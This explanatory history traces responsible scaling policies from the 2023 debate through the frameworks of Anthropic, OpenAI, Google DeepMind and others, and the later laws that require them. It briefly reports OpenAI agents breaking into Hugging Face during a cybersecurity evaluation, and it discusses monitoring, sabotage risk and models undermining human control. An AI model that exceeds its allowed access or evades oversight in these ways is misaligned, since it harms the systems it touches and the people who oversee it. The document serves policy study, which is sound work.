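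Neither organisation says in its account who drafted the pause commitment or the emergency clause, who chose the fourfold testing interval and the sixfold buffer, or whether ARC Evals commented on Amodei's drafts. Anthropic's thanks for "substantial advice and collaboration" could cover anything from a few meetings to detailed editing.

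## The October 2023 dispute over voluntary policies

In October 2023, people who worried about AI risk began arguing in public about responsible scaling policies, mostly on their own forums. The main participants thought that AI might cause a catastrophe and that companies' promises would not be enough to prevent one. They disagreed about whether such promises would make stronger measures easier or harder to get later.

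### A pause now or a pause on conditions

On 14 October, Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, published *RSPs are pauses done right*, addressed to people who wanted AI development to pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of what would justify starting again, and Hubinger thought they should campaign for companies to put that condition in an RSP. He found the existing calls for a pause too vague for a company or government to act on.

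He also thought RSPs would be easier to get, because their strictest conditions apply only to more powerful future models, and companies and governments give up possible future gains more willingly than gains they already have. Early successes would bring more influence, much as US presidents who get one law through Congress find it easier to pass the next. If 80% of companies had adopted safety standards while the rest continued without them, governments would have an obvious remedy.

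Hubinger believed evaluators could already test reliably whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but not whether it would try to. He therefore wanted every RSP to say openly that nobody yet knew which tests could show that a model was safe if it might be capable of taking over from humans. Under his plan, companies could not go further until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to design those tests.

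A company is unlikely to accept such a halt voluntarily, so Hubinger's plan has governments make RSPs compulsory. A review posted under his essay in early 2025 argued that he should have said this more bluntly. The reviewer thought that RSPs enforced through international regulation might roughly be "pauses done right", but that voluntary ones were not. The reviewer also no longer saw a likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time. Hubinger replied, correctly, that government action was already the second step of his plan, although the essay's title doesn't mention it.

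Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked RSPs from the other side in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (October 2023). They wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, to stop immediately. They wrote that when they argued for this, AI companies cited RSPs against them as evidence that there was an acceptable way to continue. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also objected to ARC Evals calling its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground".

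Leahy and Gabe's harshest charge was that many people in AI safety were lying. They claimed that these people privately thought development should stop, but were much louder in public about their support for RSPs. They singled out Christiano for his silence.

Christiano answered in the comments that he had never hidden his views, and linked to his post, *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote there that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately. But he thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to danger.

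He was less sure about a pause confined to large training runs in the West. He thought developers could catch up quickly afterward if factories kept making chips, and that some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter objected that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for this kind of catch-up.

Karnofsky went further than Christiano. In *We're Not Ready*, he put the chance of something like a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the current way. He would have preferred a worldwide pause covering general improvements to AI, the algorithms behind them, and building more of the most useful hardware. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps.

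He worried that campaigning for this would produce something much weaker. He would probably have welcomed a US law against training runs larger than those used for the best existing models, even if it was poorly enforced at first, because it would signal to other countries that the threat was serious. He thought a pause would be bad if it was patchily enforced, did not limit hardware or algorithms, and rested on executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. He had little confidence in either judgement.

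These statements largely answer the charge of concealment, at least for Christiano and Karnofsky. They also show that neither man thought a conditional pause was better than a well-enforced global one. Karnofsky supported RSPs as a compromise to win over people who were all less worried than he was. Leahy and Gabe had no particular reason to accept that compromise.

Karnofsky also considered whether RSPs would help companies resist regulation. In his view, if there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted, lawmakers would treat the industry's own rules as a minimum. If there wasn't, having conditional pauses in those rules at all would be a major benefit. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the case that worried the critics, in which undecided lawmakers see a company's policy and conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

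Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He said he was no policy expert, but people who knew more had broadly given him the impression that RSPs would help. In most of the discussions of RSPs he had seen, the likely alternative was to do less. Leahy and Gabe also relied on their own conversations, so neither side had much evidence.

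All three defenders had ties to ARC or Anthropic, and Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

### How much risk is acceptable?

On 25 October, Simeon Campos published a detailed technical criticism, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies.

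In conventional risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. It then looks systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, and makes changes until the risks are within its limit. After that, it keeps monitoring the risks and reports them to the people who would be harmed.

Campos argued that ARC Evals and Anthropic had skipped the first step, which was to say how much danger they would tolerate, and had gone straight to the abilities that might signal danger. Under one of ARC Evals' sample limits, a model would be too dangerous if it made most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs were without AI. Campos asked why the limit should be most of them, and whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10%. A company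 that had promised, for example, to keep the chance of killing more than 1% of humanity below 0.1% would have some basis for an answer.

He made the same complaint about Anthropic's wording. Anthropic considered an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, but "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. If the model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been very unlucky. Anthropic had defined how much damage counted as a catastrophe, but not what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

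The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have an estimated core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos pointed out that engineers began making such estimates in the 1970s, when they understood nuclear accidents poorly.

Putting a number on the risk may not have constrained an AI company much in 2023, because experts disagreed so widely that a company could get the estimate it wanted by choosing whom to ask. Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew about the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers were several times higher than 1%, up to 5%. But a supporter of RSPs in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue published after Christiano's post, wasn't very worried about ASL-3 models. Karnofsky's range for the broader risk was 10% to 90%.

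Campos's answer to this was that an independent body should choose a representative panel to estimate things like the yearly chance that China or Russia would steal an ASL-3 model, and publish its methods. His complaint about "unlikely" is also sound even if precise estimates are impossible, because Anthropic could have said roughly what it meant by the word.

He also wanted a systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of. He noted that engineers at Chernobyl had not believed such an accident was possible. Hubinger had already partly answered this in his essay. He expected most dangerous abilities to improve together, so tests for almost any of them should give a warning, and researchers could check whether this was true. Such a warning would help with an ability missing from a company's list, but not with an accident caused by weak security or an unexpected combination of systems.

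The two participants in the dialogue had a more specific disagreement. The supporter thought that evaluators could tell when a model began to pose more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, even if the model tried to hide its abilities. The critic was more worried that a company that had stopped would have enormous financial reasons to find some way of meeting the conditions for starting again, and that a model might meet them without being safe. The supporter agreed that those conditions were very hard to write. The tests were therefore more convincing for deciding when to stop than for deciding when it was safe to continue, but an RSP needs tests that can do both.

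Campos thought the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", nullified the commitments, because every AI company considers itself one of the good ones. The duty to inform the authorities didn't reassure him, since a government alert enough to respond would not have needed a company to step in. He acknowledged that Anthropic's own version was weaker.

None of the three defenders' posts addresses this directly. Karnofsky shared the worry behind the clause, fearing that weak regulation would drive cautious people out of AI development while others raced ahead. The 2025 reviewer of Hubinger's essay found voluntary RSPs useful as long as a company was open about when it would go ahead without reasonable safety. Declaring an escape clause is more honest than keeping it secret, but Campos was right that a policy with such a clause mainly commits the company to explaining itself.

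Supporters agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but one replied to Campos that what mattered was whether RSPs would make better regulation easier to pass later. The supporter expected lawmakers to get many more chances to regulate as AI's economic importance grew. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive too soon for that. He asked for an example of any industry that had greatly raised its standards within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes to do so.

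### The name and the definition

Campos also objected to the word "responsible". He wrote that if there was a 1% chance of catastrophe, the honest name would be "catastrophic scaling". He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would not imply, before anyone had run a test, that scaling would continue.

James Payor, whose comments the dialogue quotes, liked the content of RSPs but thought the name implied that there was no reason to simply stop. He would have preferred "AGI Scaling Policy". The critic in the dialogue proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would say when they would stop and when they would resume. The supporter preferred this to "RSP", though it left out the safety measures that determine whether a pause is necessary.

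Christiano conceded much of this. He thought a very good, well-implemented RSP might cut the risk tenfold but could still leave private companies imposing a 1% risk of extinction on everyone, and that people could reasonably complain this was not responsible. He saw some value in making companies defend the claim that they were acting responsibly, but he disliked the false sense of security and acknowledged that the name might be wrong.

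The larger problem was that people used "RSP" to mean different things. In the dialogue, the critic complained that supporters moved between Anthropic's actual policy and an ideal that existed mainly in the minds of people at ARC Evals. When Christiano spoke of a tenfold reduction in risk, he meant the ideal. He claimed much less for Anthropic's policy, which he thought reduced risk by making protections more urgent and a pause more likely. A lawmaker who heard both called an RSP could easily credit Anthropic's policy with the benefits of the ideal.

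Part of the dispute was over ARC Evals' definition, which says an RSP "specifies" what level of AI ability a developer is prepared to handle safely. The critic pointed out that a company can only state what it believes it can handle, and that stating this doesn't settle whether it can. The supporter suggested adding the word "claim", so that outsiders would have something to dispute.

It was also unclear whether an RSP was a forecast of what a company would do or a binding promise. The critic thought companies that expected to be held to their words would avoid saying anything definite about the hardest decisions, and gave Anthropic's unfinished ASL-4 as an example. A commenter on Hubinger's essay wanted Anthropic to publish its best current safety plan for ASL-4 and, if it thought the plan wasn't good enough, to say so. The supporter in the dialogue thought a policy could include both firm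 rules and tentative guesses, and gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of filling in ASL-4 within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. The critic roughly agreed but feared the other 40%, in which Anthropic would have won safety researchers' support for a promise it never completed.

### What ARC Evals changed on 26 October

ARC Evals edited its post the day after Campos published his criticism. It said it was responding to unnamed readers who feared it would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. The date doesn't show that Campos's essay prompted the edit, because Leahy and Gabe had made similar complaints before him and he had already been discussing RSPs with people involved in them.

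The table compares the opening summary of ARC Evals' original post with the edited one.

| Subject | Original, 26 September | Edited, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Value of RSPs | "One of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | Widespread, high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual" |
| Voluntary commitments | No statement on whether they would be enough | ARC Evals expects them to be insufficient |
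| Regulation | RSPs can help to test ideas for later rules | The same, but RSPs are not a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future" |
| Supporters of a moratorium | RSPs are a "pragmatic middle ground" between them and people who think it is too early to worry | RSPs are "intended to appeal to both" |
| Accuracy of tests | No caveat | RSPs work as intended only if the tests are accurate enough |
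| What adopting an RSP signals | The developer "will in fact" recognise danger and react appropriately | Ideally, how likely the developer is to do so |

ARC Evals also deleted the word "safely" from a sentence about the protections a company needs in order to continue development.

Of the objections, ARC Evals answered the one about regulation most clearly. Campos had wanted developers to admit that they couldn't show RSPs were sufficient, and ARC Evals went further by saying that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also wrote that it had designed RSPs for companies, not policymakers, but by then politicians in California and Britain were already discussing responsible scaling. Hubinger wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory.

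ARC Evals made a partial concession on the question of an immediate pause. Its original summary had ranked RSPs among the most promising options available, which invited a comparison with a moratorium, so the new summary compared them only with carrying on as usual. Leahy and Gabe wanted people to say plainly that development should stop, but ARC Evals mentioned the case for an immediate global pause only in a footnote and, as an organisation, did not endorse it. It said its staff held varying views on pauses and regulation, and linked to separate statements by Christiano and Barnes.

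The new caveats made the post less likely to oversell RSPs but did little to address Campos's technical criticisms. The five components in the summary are identical in both versions, and they neither set a level of acceptable risk nor require a systematic search for unknown dangers. ARC Evals also kept its definition, the name "responsible scaling" and the escape clause.

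## Adoption by other companies and by lawmakers

The British government took up the idea while people in AI safety were still arguing about it. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and published its own guide to what such policies might contain. The guide's chapter *Responsible capability scaling* described an emerging way for companies to decide whether to develop or release a model, with strong internal accountability and "external verification processes". Like Anthropic, the government treated merely possessing a dangerous model as a risk.

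In an update for the summit dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a "Preparedness Framework".

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, the company rates each model as low, medium, high or critical on four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy" (which includes autonomous replication), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It first rates the model without safeguards to decide how well to guard the weights, then rates it again with safeguards. It can release the model only if the second rating is medium or lower on every risk, and can develop it further only if that rating is high or lower.

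OpenAI would rate a model high if it could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI could keep training that model but could not release it until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The company promised to tighten its security by the time a model reached high, but didn't say that it would stop training if the tighter security wasn't ready. ARC Evals wanted a developer in that position to avoid building more models with the same ability.

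OpenAI would have to stop developing a model rated "critical", for instance one that could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal human instruction. It could resume only when its safeguards had lowered the rating to "high", although it could continue work that made the model safer in the meantime.

OpenAI's policy included all five components that ARC Evals asked for in some form. It described four levels for every risk, whereas Anthropic's first policy gave only a general description of dangerous misuse. But OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and its sample tests had an X in place of a pass mark. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, twice as often as Anthropic, which planned to test at every fourfold increase. It also planned to test versions of the model that it had specially trained for the misuse in question. The protections were the vaguest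 part, mostly a list of measures that better security "might require".

OpenAI went further than Anthropic had on accountability. It promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results and safeguards, although an internal advisory group or the company's leaders would decide how often. In one worked example, OpenAI assumed that "qualified and effective auditors can be found". The chief executive or a delegate would make the final decisions, and the board could reverse them.

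OpenAI did not include an escape clause, but it did include a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers missing from its list. Two months earlier, Campos had criticised ARC Evals and Anthropic for omitting such a search.

OpenAI recognised "other organizations" for contributing, for example by publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", and linked those words to ARC Evals' post without naming ARC Evals. The link shows that OpenAI knew of the proposal by December, but not that the proposal shaped OpenAI's framework.

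### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May 2024, the week before a second international AI summit, in Seoul. The framework sets seven "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. They cover autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The autonomy level is close to ARC Evals' main example, a model that can pay for and run copies of itself.

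Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The tests were meant to give a warning early enough that a model couldn't reach a critical level before the next round.

If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would put further development or deployment "on hold", or it would "implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. The company described five levels of security and four levels of protection for deployment, but did not say which levels each dangerous ability would require. It left that for later versions, along with how to involve independent outsiders.

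Google DeepMind's framework therefore includes the limits and evaluations ARC Evals called for, only partly includes the protections and response, and largely lacks accountability. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical essay published within days, pointed out that the company often used the word "aim" and never "commit". It argued that without a link between test results and protections, there was nothing precise enough to commit to. This criticism is fair, although Google DeepMind had called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) also stressed that stronger protections could slow innovation and reduce access to useful abilities.

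The same critic thought OpenAI's thresholds were far too high, and complained that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without sharing the ratings. The complaint about thresholds has some merit, because OpenAI could keep developing a model until it was almost able to survive on its own.

Google DeepMind credited METR much more clearly than OpenAI had. It thanked METR by name for "contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling", using the British government's term, and cited ARC Evals' post alongside the government's guide and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR evidently contributed directly, but the acknowledgement doesn't specify what. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind had made the weakest promises.

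The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, credits several organizations with starting such frameworks. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces them to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR published "an initial primer".

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to Painter's 2025 talk, each company agreed to write a policy that set specific capability thresholds and stated the security and safety measures each threshold would require. A few laboratories had already chosen to write such policies, but now companies from several continents had promised governments that they would do so.

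The Seoul promise led more companies to adopt frameworks. When Google DeepMind published its framework, the critic noted that Meta had "nothing like an RSP". Some companies were still finishing their frameworks when Painter spoke in February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris. By December 2025, Meta and eight other newcomers had one. OpenAI (2025) reported its framework to the Paris summit as progress on its commitments, although it had published the framework five months before making the Seoul promise.

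In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the signatories, listed six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

### METR's comparison of twelve policies

METR first compared three companies' policies in August 2024. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covered twelve. METR sorted the companies' wording under nine headings, printed the relevant passages and counted how many policies addressed each topic. It presented the results as a description of current practice and made no recommendations.

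| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
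| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The elements that nearly all the policies share are the easiest for a company to promise, because every company will protect its products somehow, make someone responsible and revise the policy from time to time. Only six policies have conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The policy of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, has no conditions for halting either.

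The counts also group very different promises. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA referred only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counted xAI under halting deployment because the company set test scores as conditions for release, but one of those conditions allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time on a test of honesty. For Google DeepMind, METR quoted examples of when the company would find a model's risk acceptable, so a reader has to infer that it would otherwise stop. Two of the eight policies that METR counted under halting development, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, do not plainly promise to halt it.

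METR compared the companies' written policies but did not check whether the companies had followed them. Some of the policy wording is also out of date. Anthropic ended its pause commitment in February 2026, and the second version of Meta's policy, retitled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks it covers.

Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that ARC Evals had studied most closely, did not become a standard threshold. Of the twelve policies, only that of Magic, a startup that builds coding models, lists it by name. The most common dangers in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Painter had changed his mind too, and told his audience that automated research now seemed to him the more important threshold, since it is hard to put a limit on any other ability once AI can improve AI.

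### Templates and advice

METR also helps companies write their policies, which gives it a stake in documents it may later have to judge. It offers to support laboratories considering a policy, and has written two example frameworks, which it calls "illustrative only". One is for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced. METR (2025) based the August 2025 version of the other mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice and partly on its own comparison of company policies. It placed that version in the public domain, so any company can copy it.

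By early 2025, according to Painter, METR was directly advising many companies. They often asked which tests could stand in for each threshold, and whether the tests measured what AI added beyond an ordinary internet search. They also asked whether they could afford the required security. Painter mentioned a startup of about 30 people that might have to stop its research and put everyone on security. Large companies had plenty of security experts and mostly wanted to know what their competitors had promised.

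A template helps a small company publish a respectable policy and makes policies easier to compare. It also makes a well-written policy weaker evidence that the company has thought hard about its own models.

### What lawmakers required

Later laws made some of this compulsory. State senator Scott Wiener, who had consulted ARC about his earlier bill, introduced California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. According to the provisions quoted in METR's comparison, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies protections and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and must not retaliate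 against employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 addresses one of the objections from 2023, that a company could ignore its own policy without consequence. But the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and protections, and the provisions METR quotes don't require a company to pause when it crosses a threshold. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the company must comply with whatever it writes, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest, as the critic in the 2023 dialogue feared.

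New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and lets them choose the thresholds and protections.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities in tests, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, including any parts withheld from the public.

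The Code also contains a conditional halt. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must take appropriate measures first. The company still draws up the tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable, and METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Campos had wanted developers to settle that before anything else.

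### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies in 2026

Google DeepMind's policy now depends more openly on what other companies do. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the conditions under which the company will accept a model's risk. One consideration is whether other publicly available models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more probably adds little danger. The company's security can also count as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For misuse, the company requires deployment protections only before an external release, not before internal use or further development.

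Judging a release by the danger it adds to that already posed by other developers' models is sound for any single release, but if every developer does this, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Anthropic's first policy avoided this problem by ruling out such comparisons. ARC Evals would have required a company to declare that it was continuing because of its rivals, whereas Google DeepMind can consider rivals in an ordinary risk assessment.

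Version 3.1 also adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe dangers. One of these levels applies to a model that is stealthy and understands its situation well enough that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company then has to assess that risk periodically, including the risk from its own internal use of the model. The 2024 autonomy level is no longer on the list of critical levels. The company still cites METR, now through METR's index of policies.

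OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. METR's comparison shows that the new version no longer tracked persuasion and replaced the promise of independent audits with a promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if OpenAI thought a release warranted it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices met California's law and the EU Code. This document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

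In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard.

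OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first critical model.

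OpenAI, a leading developer, had found a dangerous ability before release and delayed valuable training while it improved its protections, much as ARC Evals had hoped. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the policy, because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in, and a company in that position might have slowed down without any framework. The halt was also partial, and whether it satisfied the framework depends on whether the new safeguards met a critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

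The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI concluded from the summer's events that it needed to go beyond the existing framework, and said it would rewrite the framework.

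## Anthropic removes its pause commitment, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The first three revisions kept the promise to pause, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it.

### The 2024 and 2025 revisions

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company's first policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025, opens with the same words.

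Anthropic mainly loosened the rules on testing. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because nobody could predict with confidence how much more training would make a model dangerous. It allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. It replaced the fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that the model was still far enough from each threshold. Autonomous replication now triggered more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically stronger protections, as it had before. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

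Anthropic had struggled to follow its first policy exactly. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities from some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from each lapse to be minimal. The buffer lapse matters more than the short delay, because the buffer was Anthropic's reason for thinking it could safely keep training between tests.

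Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, point out that the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency". Under the 2024 clause, which appeared in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to pause.

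In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. When the company abandoned the scheme a year later, ASL-4 was still largely undefined, much as the critic in the 2023 dialogue had feared.

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Changing a standard just as you have to meet it looks bad, but Anthropic's argument was reasonable. The biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, than from theft by an employee.

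### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy because the risk from AI depends on what every developer does. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

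The new policy therefore has two lists of protections, one that Anthropic plans to follow whatever its competitors do and one that the whole industry would need to follow to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic supports the protections on the second list but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For some dangers, the two lists are similar. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, and expects them to meet the industry standard. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

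The lists differ most for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. Meeting this standard would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, which would protect the weights against theft by states. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, assess the model's alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks and publish what it finds, but it does not promise that these measures will be enough.

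Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

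Anthropic also removed a lower threshold that its models were approaching. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, version 2.2 required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out, and the assessments more subjective than it would have liked. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold for AI research. Anthropic had been working on the change for a year and had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so this was not a sudden escape from the requirement. But the company no longer had to decide whether its models had crossed the threshold it found hardest to judge.

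| Subject | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 2, 2024–25 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready | Pause until they are | Pause until they are | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors are well protected |
| Exception for competitors | Extreme emergency | A competitor passes a threshold without equivalent protections | No longer needed |
| Security against states | Theft only at significant expense to a state; more at higher levels | Stronger standard at higher thresholds, largely undefined | Level 4 recommended to the whole industry |
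| Public reporting | Test results "where possible" | Overviews of reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside review of the risk assessment | None promised | Input from outside experts | Compulsory in narrow circumstances |

### Reports in place of a promise

Anthropic added three things to compensate for what it had removed. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress. It calls the goals "not hard commitments" but says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. By October it had completed one of the harder goals, an automated search for jailbreaks that would match everyone in its public bounty programme. According to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished almost three months early.

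The second addition is a regular Risk Report on all the models Anthropic has released and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its protections and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it considers the risk from the industry's models high and is continuing partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

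This is closer to ARC Evals' escape clause than anything in Anthropic's earlier policies was, because the company has to admit the danger openly. But ARC Evals treated continuing as an exception to a general rule of stopping, and version 3.0 has no such rule.

The third addition is external review. Anthropic gives an outside organisation a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report, and the organisation publishes its opinion of the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The review is compulsory only if the report covers a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. It said it would try to get reviews sooner, and METR has since carried out several.

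### Four more versions by July

Anthropic made four smaller revisions in the following months. On 2 April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it to. The fuller wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This states an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

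On 29 April, version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an external review at any time, and the reviewer needs the Trust's approval.

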